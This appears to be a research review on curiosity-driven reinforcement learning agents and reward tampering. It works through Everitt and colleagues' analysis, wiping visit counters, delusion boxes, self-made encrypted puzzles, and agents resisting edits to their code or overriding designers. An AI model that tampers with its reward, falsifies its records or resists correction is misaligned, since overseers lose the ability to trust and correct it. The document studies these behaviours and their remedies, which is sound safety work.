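The psychologist Charles Catania objected to this idea in 1975 because someone who can take a reward at any time doesn't need to earn it. The student could watch the episode now, so something other than the episode must explain why she finishes the chapter first. Catania thought that what people call self-reinforcement is better understood as keeping track of one's own behaviour and noticing when it meets a standard.

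Albert Bandura replied in 1976 that people do hold back freely available rewards until they meet their own standards, and that doing so affects how hard they work. He attributed their restraint to standards learned from others, the expectation of later benefits, and other people's disapproval of unearned rewards. He thereby answered the claim that self-reward makes no difference, but he also conceded a good deal to Catania, because this restraint depends partly on influences outside the reward itself.

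The objection is stronger for artificial agents. An agent that only maximises its reward has no reason to wait unless waiting leads to more reward. To make it earn a reward it could just take, the designer has to supply a substitute for Bandura's standards and social pressure. In Agent57 the substitute is the game score, in the studies of learned rewards it is the extrinsic return, and in System M it would be the fitness function.

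### Does the agent learn more, or does the signal just go up?

These cases suggest testing any way of keeping up a learning drive by checking whether it raises learning itself or only the signal that stands for learning. An agent can get either result at every depth of control.

| What the agent changes | Learning rises if | Only the signal rises if |
|---|---|---|
| Its situation | The new place has patterns it can learn | The new place is merely random, and the reward is prediction error |
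| Its goals | It practises things just beyond its ability | Chance swings in its self-tests look like progress |
| The weight β | It explores further and finds something new | The same visits simply earn more |
| Memory or needs | The world has changed since it stored its records | It revisits a world that has stayed the same |
| The reward rule | The new rule leads it to something learnable | The new rule pays whatever it does |

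To apply the test, a researcher needs to assess what the agent can predict or do, using a measure it cannot influence, and compare the result with that of an agent that has the same amount of experience but does not regulate its own motivation. The separate test episodes in Colas and colleagues' experiments come close to this. Task scores, which Agent57 and the learned rewards rely on, are weaker evidence of learning, because an agent can also score better by exploring less and using what it already knows.

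Frequent exploration is also weak evidence. In the box experiment, some rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best reward did, but the agent then did not take the time to eat. In the search for the invisible goal, the learned reward did best by ending exploration as soon as the agent found the goal.

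## When does keeping up one's own drive become reward tampering?

A cleaning robot can restore its faded bonus by going out into the garden or by erasing its visit counts. Most people would call only the erasure tampering. But it is hard to give a general rule that separates the two, because both raise the robot's reward and the robot may do either for that reason.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning a way of getting reward, if the agent can bring it about and it increases the reward the agent observes. Because this criterion is about incentives, it should still hold as agents become more capable. Their analysis covers rewards for a task set by designers, and they leave "instrumental goals arising from intrinsic objectives" to future work. Applying it to a learning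 drive takes extra steps, and not all of their remedies carry over.

### Causal influence diagrams

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its reward and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

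Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of an algorithm that picks posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. Its decision can reach its reward by two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the algorithm to show posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that change the user's opinions and make the clicks more predictable. One can check whether the algorithm could gain from changing opinions by supposing that the user sees the usual post but holds the opinions that some other post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the algorithm can influence its reward through the user's opinions.

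If a diagram has no chain of arrows running from the agent's decision through a variable to the reward, influencing that variable cannot be an instrumental goal. If there is such a chain, the agent may have that goal, depending on the numerical relationships the arrows represent. In a milder case, the variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent would then influence it only to make it more informative, as when a robot cleans its camera lens.

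### Tampering with the rule

Everitt and colleagues allow the reward function to change over time. At step t, the agent observes the reward

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t stands for the reward rule in force at that step. The designers have an intended rule in mind, and they hope that the actual rule will match it as long as certain conditions hold, for instance that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not dodge corrections. Reward-function tampering means influencing the rule by breaking one of these conditions. An action therefore counts as tampering only relative to what the designers assumed. A bare list of states, actions and rewards does not contain that information.

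Their running example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks instead. If the agent passes the square that represents the user, the user corrects both settings. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

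The remedy is to score plans by the current reward rule. An ordinary agent at step k adds up R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, so a plan scores higher if it makes later rules give more reward. The modified agent adds up R(S_t; Θ_k), applying today's rule to every future step, so changing the rule later adds nothing to a plan's score today. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem while designing programs that can rewrite any part of themselves.

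If such an agent expects its later choices to follow a different rule, it has a reason to protect the present one, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as if it will always follow the present rule, it neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, so the user's correction takes effect and the agent gathers diamonds. This result holds only if the rule cannot directly affect the world and rewards depend on the state of the world, not on what the rule will later be.

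Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a training method. When an experience brings a reward that differs from what the agent's model of its reward predicted, the method checks the experience before the agent learns from it:

1. It trains one copy of the agent with the new experience in memory and another without it.
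2. It scores both resulting policies by the agent's current estimates of reward, which stay frozen during the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

On four grid tasks and three simulated robots, this method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the observed reward. It needs some initial data free of exploitation. Without that data, the agent did no better than an ordinary learner, because its current estimates gave it no reason to prefer the intended behaviour. None of the tasks used a learning drive. A bonus that changes with each visit would often differ from the agent's prediction even when nothing had corrupted it, so it is unclear how well the method would distinguish corruption from the normal effects of learning.

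### Tampering with the input

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. The extreme case is the delusion box, a device that gives the agent complete control over this input.

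An agent can influence its input without tampering with it. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and its designers expect that. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as changing the relationship between the relevant facts and the observation beyond its intended range.

Scoring plans by the current rule does not help here, because that rule also counts the fake diamonds. One alternative is to compute reward from the full history of actions and observations, which includes the taping. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable rule exists whenever some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task. But the rule in their argument rewards exactly that sequence, which in the grid means one step up, one step right and then stopping. Designers who already knew the right sequence could program it directly. A useful rule would have to determine from the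 history whether the agent had done the task, by whatever method.

Another alternative, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens still has reason to track where the real diamonds are, because it needs this to predict what it will see once the picture comes off. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one encoding would misinterpret the other, so the agent has to score plans by its current predictive model as well as its current reward function.

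Opryshko and colleagues found a similar dependence on accurate beliefs. In one of their grid tasks, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Why a learning drive is a hard case

For a task reward, designers can aim to close every route to the reward except the one that runs through the task. They can't do this for a count bonus, which has to respond to the agent because it is supposed to shrink as the agent explores. An honest visit and an erasure influence it by routes of the same shape:

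visit → counter → bonus

erase → counter → bonus

Influence on the reward cannot be the fault here. An agent that never influenced its counter would never record any exploration.

It is also unclear whether the counter is part of the reward rule or part of its input. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes the count bonus both ways. If the agent cannot see its visit counts, they act as changing parameters of the reward, and the bonus for the same room shrinks with each visit for no reason the agent can observe. If the counts are part of the state the agent observes, the reward is a fixed function of that enlarged state. The rewards are the same either way. The paper uses the enlarged state because it makes the bonus easier to learn from, and this improved exploration for several kinds of bonus. It also points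 out that bonuses based on learned models raise the same issue, because the models' weights change during training.

They were interested in efficient learning, but the choice also affects tampering. An agent that sees its counter can learn what changes it, including any action that erases it. The two ways of writing the bonus also need different remedies.

### An illustration: wiping the counter

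In a hypothetical example, an agent has visited a room 99 times. Each visit earns a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the visit count including the current visit. The agent has ten steps left and does not discount future rewards. At each step it can either visit the room again or reset the count to zero, which earns no reward.

If it doesn't wipe the counter, it makes visits 100 to 109 and collects

1/√100 + 1/√101 + … + 1/√109 ≈ 0.98

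If it wipes the counter first, it gets nothing for one step, and then the nine remaining visits count as numbers 1 to 9:

0 + 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√9 ≈ 4.70

An ordinary reward-maximising agent resets the counter. It learns no more about the room than it otherwise would, and makes one fewer visit.

Suppose the counter is part of the reward rule. An agent that scores plans by today's rule treats the count as fixed at its current value, so it assigns every future visit the next visit's reward, 0.1. Wiping the counter then scores 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 and not wiping scores 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, so the agent doesn't wipe it. The difference comes only from the step lost to wiping. If wiping took no time, the agent would be indifferent between the two plans.

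The same freezing distorts the agent's exploration. A room it has never entered gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit, and with a frozen counter the agent plans as if every later visit would give 1 too. It therefore expects 10 from ten visits that actually give about 5.02. An agent that updates its plan after every step would notice the mistake after entering the room, but by then it might be unable to leave. Suppose one door leads to a single new room and locks for ten steps, while another leads through a two-step tunnel with no bonus to eight new rooms. The agent expects 10 from the locked room and 8 from the tunnel, so it picks the locked room and gets about 5.02. Ordinary learners make a milder version of this mistake because their estimates lag behind a fading bonus.

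An agent that expects its reward rule to change may have a reason to preserve the present one. With a count bonus, preserving the rule means stopping the counter, so the agent would resist having its own learning recorded. An agent that ignores future changes to the rule is clearly preferable in this case.

Suppose instead that the counter is an input and the rule is the formula 1/√N. Freezing the formula changes nothing, because the agent expects N to be small after a wipe. Wiping still scores 4.70, against 0.98 for not wiping. Counting visits from the full history does help, because the 99 earlier visits remain in it. The nine visits after a wipe are then numbers 100 to 108 and earn about 0.88 in total, so the agent does better without wiping. It also predicts correctly that a new room will become familiar.

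| How the agent scores a plan | Wipe the counter, then visit nine times | Visit ten times without wiping | Visit a new room ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the counter as it will stand at each step | 4.70 | 0.98 | 5.02 |
| By today's counter, frozen | 0.90 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| By the number of visits in the full history | 0.88 | 0.98 | 5.02 |

The full history is the better remedy in this example, provided the agent cannot edit it. If the agent can delete entries from the log of its visits, it can tamper with the log instead of the counter. The formula needs protection too, because a rule against tampering has no effect once the agent has replaced it. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining rewards based on history with one of the remedies for reward-function tampering. For a count bonus, that means freezing the formula and letting the count rise with the history.

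Another of their remedies has the agent follow the rule that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For a task reward, this shows what the user would have wanted without the agent's interference. But the remedy fails here if the rule includes the counter and the safe policy never enters the new room, because the count for that room stays at zero however often the agent really goes in. The bonus would never fade, and updating the plan would not correct it.

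Bonuses based on learned models are harder to protect than count bonuses, whose correct values can be calculated from the log. Checking a prediction-error bonus would require working out how well a model should predict after learning from everything in the log, which could mean training another model. But an agent has a reason not to erase its model of the world, because it needs that model to plan. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has a similar reason not to tamper with its inputs when it shares observations with its reward function, because it needs those observations to be accurate. An agent has no such reason to preserve a visit counter that is used only to compute a bonus.

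### Borderline cases

Seeking new surroundings is the easiest case to judge. The robot in the garden leaves the formula alone and changes the counter only by having new experiences. This is true even if the new place is worthless. The random digits on the lit display of Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine teach the agent nothing, but they are surprising, and a reward for surprise measures that correctly. The fault lies in the choice of reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction between exploiting a measurement that captures the goal poorly and interfering with the measurement. Exploitation calls for a better reward, while interference calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) compares a noisy television with an action that fills an agent's needs directly, since the agent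 controls both and neither helps with the task. Their effects are similar, but only the action that fills the needs falsifies a record.

An agent can also get more reward by spreading out its learning, even if it learns less overall. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that does not know four independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can learn all four at once, or learn three one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities it gives to the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once gives a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit gives 1, so learning three in sequence gives 3. The agent has not tampered with anything, and rewarding information gain instead would remove the problem, because the complete answer would then earn 4 bits and the partial one 3.

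Deliberate forgetting is a harder case. Clearing an old count can help when the world has changed, such as when a locked gate opens, but it is the same operation as the wipe in the calculation. A full-history count prevents both, unless the open gate is counted as a new state. Designers can avoid this conflict by building recovery into the rule, as Dyna-Q+ does with its time-based bonus.

If memory clears on a schedule, as in Never Give Up, an agent that planned across episodes might deliberately lose a game to trigger the clearing. It would be using a reset that the designers provided, but at a time they probably did not intend.

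Lowering one's standards can also be legitimate, since practising an easier version of a task is a normal way to learn it. Suppose a robot arm gets within 5 centimetres of its target in two attempts out of ten and within 20 centimetres in eight. If it changes the tolerance from 5 to 20 centimetres, its success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and a reward for learning progress gives it 0.6 even though it is no more skilful. The reward is false because the arm compares results under two different standards. If it also rescored its old attempts at 20 centimetres, the measured progress would be zero, and it could still practise the easier goal. Compression progress, which rewards an agent for learning to describe its experience more compactly, has this safeguard built in because it evaluates the old and new methods of description on the same history.

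### A criterion and its weak points

These cases suggest a criterion with two conditions. An agent tampers with its learning drive if:

1. it changes the reward rule, or a record or standard that the rule reads, by some route other than the experience which that record or standard is supposed to reflect; and
2. given what the agent knows at the time, the change is not expected to help it learn, judged by a measure that the change cannot affect.

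Clearing the count in an unchanged room meets both conditions. If the agent has evidence that the gate has opened, clearing the count there meets only the first condition, so it counts as regulation. Watching the random display or rationing the four bits meets only the second, so each is a case of a badly chosen reward. Going into the garden to find something it can learn meets neither condition.

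Work on other kinds of reward gives some support to the first condition. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers value. It predicts both the reward its sensors will report and the reward it should expect given its beliefs about those values, and it may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. If a chess program fixes its sensor to report a win, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about winning positions do not justify that certainty. The rule therefore forbids fixing the sensor without anyone having to list that action. They compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. If you decided to look at a picture of milk held in front of your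 eyes instead, that decision would change your belief. In the calculation above, the wiped counter would give a bonus of 1 for a room in which 99 remembered visits justify only 0.1.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) offers another approach, letting an agent respond to something without using it as a means to an end. In one test, a person is standing on the shorter of two paths. An agent trained in the usual way pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the modified objective, it takes the long path when the person is in the way but can still use the short one when it is free. Similarly, a curious agent should go where its counter is low without lowering the count itself. Blocking every route through the counter would freeze it, and the room would again stay new for ever, so the designer has to block only the agent's ability to wipe the counter.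 This is feasible for a counter, but in a neural network learning and forgetting both change the same weights, and it may be impossible to separate the routes cleanly.

The second condition depends on how one measures learning. Counting visits would not reveal the open gate, and testing predictions would reveal it only if the test included the gate. *BAMDP Shaping* offers a general way to think about the measure, judging intrinsic rewards by how well they signal the value of information and the value of opportunity. In Viteri and colleagues' more formal comparison, one way of acting teaches at least as much as another if its records can be processed to reproduce what the other would have shown. An agent that inspects the alarm can generate the display's random digits, since it knows the rule behind them, but an agent that watches the display cannot work out the answer about the alarm.

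Even that comparison is sometimes inconclusive. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two unknown bits that lets the agent read only one of them. The agent would not learn more from either bit than from the other, so the criterion could not classify a change that made it switch from one to the other. They also prove that no algorithm can calculate a score of the required kind for every policy, even when there are only two possible worlds. In practice, researchers would have to rely on tests that cover part of what the agent might learn.

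The phrase "given what the agent knows" is another weak point. An agent that clears its counts because of a false alarm about a change in the world has made a mistake, whereas one that clears them to raise its reward has tampered, and their behaviour may look identical. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates an agent's intention, which concerns why it chose its policy, from an incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something. A diagram of the incentives cannot distinguish the two agents, but an experiment might. The researcher could compute the reward from a protected log, so that clearing the counts no longer raises it, and let the agent adapt. If the agent still clears the counts when there are signs of change, it probably does so for some other benefit. If it stops altogether, it was clearing them for the reward. Many agents will fall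 in between, for instance by clearing ten counts when only one room has changed.

The criterion is also more lenient than Everitt and colleagues' definition, under which an agent tampers if it breaks the conditions its designers relied on, whether or not it learns more by doing so. Suppose the designers have deliberately let a robot's curiosity about a laboratory fade, and the robot restores it because there is still a lot to discover there. By the two conditions above, the robot has regulated its drive successfully, even though it has overridden its designers' decision.

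## Would an agent that values only knowledge avoid fooling itself?

A count bonus rewards a record of learning, and that record can be wrong, so an agent can gain by wiping its visit counter. A designer might try to reward the knowledge itself instead. An agent can easily show itself a fake diamond, but it is harder to see how it could teach itself something it already knows. Theorists have studied this idea since 2011, mostly with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power. Rewarding knowledge protects an agent fairly well against faked observations, but much less well against worthless ones.

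### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the delusion box, the extreme case of input tampering, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program. The world's response passes through that program before it reaches the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows the same picture or the highest possible reward.

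Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. Each agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each program a prior weight. As observations come in, it discards the programs that fail to reproduce them. The total weight of the programs that still fit a history h is ρ(h). The agents differ only in how they score a history and how heavily they count each future step.

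The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth more than P per step. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore switches to the box at the latest when

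P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.5, that happens once the agent is two-thirds sure. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves that score. It judges success by its observations alone. If the goal is to see a full cup on the table, and faking the sight takes three steps while making coffee takes ten, the box is the better choice when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

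The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. Each wrong prediction lets it discard at least half the weight of the programs that still fit, so it makes about 100 errors in learning a world with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Learning only that it has a delusion box takes about 10 errors if all the worlds that contain one have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The agent can then make the box produce a predictable sequence and predict every later observation correctly.

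Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeker overwrites only its reward and can still observe the world, whereas the other two agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer observe it.

### What the knowledge-seeker gains by looking

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility

u(h) = −ρ(h)

and counts it at a single future step, always m steps ahead. Its score rises as ρ(h) shrinks, which happens when its observations rule out programs.

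Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts, one of which is whether the box works. The agent starts with ρ(h) = 1. If it tells the box to show a blank screen and the screen goes blank, that rules out the eight worlds where the box doesn't work, and ρ(h) falls to 1/2. But the screen stays blank in all the remaining worlds, so ρ(h) stays at 1/2 however long the agent watches it. The agent therefore has a reason to try the box once and then look at the world instead, where it can learn the other three facts and bring ρ(h) down to 1/16.

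In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge might be the only non-trivial thing an agent could value that has this property.

Ring and Orseau argue for this result in a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its world but still scores a history by how much an ignorant observer would learn from it. They only expect the learning version to behave the same way. For the result to hold, there must also be something left to learn from the world. An agent that has already reached 1/16 in the example loses nothing by watching a blank screen forever.

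An advantage of the single deadline is that it would give Viteri and colleagues' agent no reason to ration its learning. That agent earned more by learning three of its four bits one at a time than by learning all four together, but under −ρ(h) three bits would leave it at −1/8 and four would bring it to −1/16. However, the deadline moves forward with the agent. If the agent could learn everything in fewer than m steps, it loses nothing by putting off the first step until tomorrow, and the same will be true tomorrow. The choice of horizon evidently matters, since Orseau proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that the agent's exploration becomes optimal in the long run, but only for a certain class of horizons.

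Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also notes that the arguments about the first three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. His complaint that the knowledge-seeker's utility is very specialised matters more in practice. He wanted a way to avoid self-delusion that would work for the many agents people build for other purposes.

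Mixing the two kinds of reward does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent maximises r_ext + β · r_int, where r_int rewards knowledge and r_ext is the task reward, which arrives with the agent's observations. The agent can program the box to overwrite the task reward with 1 and pass everything else through unchanged. It then collects the maximum task reward and goes on learning about the world, but abandons the task. A knowledge-seeking agent is therefore immune only if it values nothing else. Ring and Orseau nevertheless suggest that such an agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

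### When noise counts as knowledge

The utility −ρ(h) has a serious defect, which is that it rises even when the agent observes only noise. Each fair coin toss halves ρ(h) whichever way it lands, so ten tosses reduce it to 1/1,024 of its starting value. This is not a mistake under Ring and Orseau's assumptions, because they treat the world as a deterministic program and each toss does reveal something about which program is running. But if the coin is truly random, the agent learns nothing it can use. Orseau conceded that this agent may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion too.

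In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, the original knowledge-seeker would choose to watch random digits on the lit display rather than learn whether the alarm will ever ring. Learning about the alarm can lower ρ(h) only to 1/2, while a single random decimal digit lowers it to 1/10. An agent that pursues −ρ(h) perfectly can therefore end up with less information than it could have had, as can one that perfectly pursues the standard curiosity objectives that Viteri and colleagues analysed.

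Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the defect by rewarding expected information gain instead. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) writes this as an average over the possible worlds, which makes it clear why noise drops out:

expected gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ), summed over the possible worlds ν

Here w(ν) is the agent's current belief in world ν, and ξ is its overall forecast, the average of all the worlds' forecasts weighted by those beliefs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one forecast is from another. If every possible world gives the same forecast, as with a coin that is fair in all of them, each term is zero.

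Suppose an agent believes theory A with probability 0.8 and theory B with probability 0.2. It can either watch a fair coin flip or run an experiment. The probability of a positive result from the experiment is 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B. The agent therefore expects a positive result with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| | Average surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
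| Watch the coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Run the experiment | 0.83 bits | 0.36 bits |

The 0.36 comes from 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.324, where 0.116 and 1.324 are the divergences of the two theories from the overall forecast. An agent that seeks surprise watches the coin, while one that seeks information runs the experiment and also inspects the alarm.

Orseau and colleagues show that their knowledge-seeking agent does not count noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The second property matters because an agent could otherwise make its predictions perfect by avoiding anything unfamiliar. In the MIRI interview, Orseau describes the extreme case, an agent that jumps into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a jump. Orseau also expected the new agent to be less single-minded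 than the old one and to switch between sources of information from time to time.

A reward for real gains in knowledge runs out, however. In the example with 16 equally likely worlds, the agent can expect to gain at most 4 bits over its whole life. It cannot restore its drive to learn by manipulating its surroundings, and it will learn more only if its beliefs allow that the world can change. If the agent assumes that a gate is permanently locked, it expects no information from checking the gate again.

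Designers can also use information gain to decide when an ordinary reward-seeking agent should explore. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes BayesExp, an algorithm that pursues reward until the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold. The agent then seeks information for a while before returning to reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so smaller and smaller expected gains can trigger exploration. This resembles a meta-controller that turns curiosity on and off according to what the agent still has to learn. But the agent pursues ordinary reward between these periods of exploration, so it can still have a reason to use a delusion box.

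These are ideals that no real machine can run in full. Ring and Orseau note that only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. Real agents use approximations, and they can exploit mistakes in those approximations.

### Compression progress and self-made puzzles

Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress is designed for agents with limited computing power. According to *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), data are interesting to such an observer for the time during which the observer is learning to predict or compress them better. The reward is the number of bits saved:

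r_int = (length of the stored history under the old description) − (length under the new one)

A record of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store until the agent notices the pattern. Afterwards it might take 20, which gives a one-time reward of 980. A record of 1,000 coin tosses still takes 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it, so noise gives no reward. Unlike information gain, this reward can come from thinking about old data. A mathematician who finds a shorter proof has made progress without observing anything new, and a limited agent should probably get some credit for such progress.

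Schmidhuber has argued that this drive would lead an agent towards science and art. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* recounts an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, raised after one of Schmidhuber's talks. Yudkowsky suggested that an agent that maximised compression would build objects that generate secret keys, use them to encrypt very regular streams of digits, and later reveal the keys. According to the entry, this would score much higher than science or art on compression, and much lower on whatever made Schmidhuber value them.

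Suppose a machine encrypts 1,000 zeros with a 128-bit key, using a cipher the agent already knows. Without the key, the output looks random, so the agent needs 1,000 bits to store it. When the machine reveals the key, the agent can instead store the key and a note that the message was all zeros, which takes about 130 bits. This saves roughly 870 bits, or nearly 1,000 if the key also counts as part of the old record. A million zeros under the same kind of key would save more than 999,000 bits. The agent can then order another stream and save bits the same way, which it can't do by rediscovering a law of physics.

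The only thing the agent has learned about the world is which key the machine used. The information gain from this would be at most 128 bits, however long the stream was. It would be zero if the machine draws each key at random by a rule the agent already knows, because the key is then as uninformative as a coin toss. An agent with unlimited computing power would not need the machine to reveal the key. It could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and would almost certainly find that only one turns the output into zeros. The puzzle rewards the agent only because it, like any real agent, lacks the computing power to do this.

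Orseau's argument, that an agent already knows what it would introduce, seems to rule this out, but that depends on who chooses the key. If the agent chooses the key and remembers it, the argument holds, because the stream never takes more than about 130 bits to store and revealing the key saves nothing.

If the agent chooses the key and then erases it from memory, the stream looks random again and the agent gets the full reward for revealing the key. This is the same problem as the wiped visit counter. A rule from Schmidhuber (2007) would help. His agents store all their sensory observations as they come and treat the data as "holy". If the record was complete, included the agent's choice of key, and could not be edited by the agent, the reward would disappear. But Orseau himself warned that an agent's memory is part of the physical world, and that it seems difficult in general for an agent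 to notice that something has altered its memory.

Yudkowsky's version needs no forgetting, because the machine chooses the key. The agent can know in advance that the message will be all zeros, that the key will arrive at noon, and that it will then save 870 bits, but it still cannot compress the stream before then. Orseau's argument fails here because an agent can know how it has arranged the world without knowing everything the arrangement will produce. Similarly, an agent can write down a random 300-digit number without knowing its factors, and it may learn something by working them out.

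The agent that erases its key tampers with its drive by the criterion set out earlier, because it changes a record and learns nothing by doing so. The agent that builds the machine does not tamper, because its record is accurate and its data really have become easier to compress. The problem in its case is what the reward measures, so protecting the memory would stop only the first agent.

A limited agent must also choose what to study before it knows how much progress it will make. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) analyses whether past progress predicts future progress well. In a related position paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber conclude that it can in theory, but that this depends heavily on which kinds of object the agent is likely to meet. An agent that makes its own puzzles controls which kinds it meets. If it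 makes encrypted zeros, its past progress on them correctly predicts further progress, so relying on that prediction would keep the agent using its machine.

### Curiosity and survival

An agent that avoids fooling itself may still be harmed by exploring. Suppose it explores with probability 1/t at step t. This is a natural schedule for an agent that should eventually find everything worth finding, because it explores less and less often but never stops for good. If each exploratory step has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a million steps is just under one in four. After a trillion steps the chance is about 6%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

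If the agent explores with probability 1/t² instead, it has about an 84% chance of surviving forever. But on average it will explore fewer than two times, however long it lives, and it may never try the most valuable thing in its world.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general result of this kind. Under an assumption about the agent's actual world, any agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable world will eventually run into something that destroys or disables it. The guarantee has to cover worlds in which an action that looks dangerous is the best one. The agent can rule those worlds out only by trying the action, and in some other world that fits the same evidence, trying it is fatal. The 10% in the example is cruder, since a sensible agent would learn to avoid some dangers, but it cannot learn about all of them in advance and still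 keep the guarantee.

The theorem concerns agents that seek reward, so it does not directly show what would happen to a knowledge-seeker. A knowledge-seeker has a reason to be cautious, because a dead agent learns nothing. Orseau and colleagues show that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, but only as far as its beliefs allow it to foresee them. Guarantees of long-run optimality give little assurance that an agent will avoid traps, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. An agent already in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal by that standard.

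Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In the simplified case they analyse, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box already gives it maximum reward and it can lose that reward only if its code changes. An agent that aims only to survive will stop exploring in some environments. If an action once led to the deletion of its code for a single step, the agent may never try that action again, even if the action has since become safe.

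The knowledge-seeker also tries to keep its code intact, because an altered version might no longer choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau describe it as somewhat more timid when its code could be altered, but it still has to explore because survival alone has no value to it. In their model, an engineer who edits the agent's code is part of the environment, like any other hazard. An agent that values only knowledge would therefore have a reason to resist the edit, unless it expected to learn more afterwards.

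## What happens in experiments when an agent can fill its own reward?

The arguments about delusion boxes concern ideal agents, which always find the highest-scoring plan. Real learning algorithms often find worse ones, so experiments can turn out differently from the theory. When researchers gave real agents control over their own intrinsic reward, the agents mostly did badly at their tasks. In the most detailed of these experiments, they also earned less total reward than they could have.

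### A television with a remote control

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) turned the noisy television thought experiment into an actual experiment. Their agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the furthest room. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal with that reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when it also received an intrinsic reward for prediction error.

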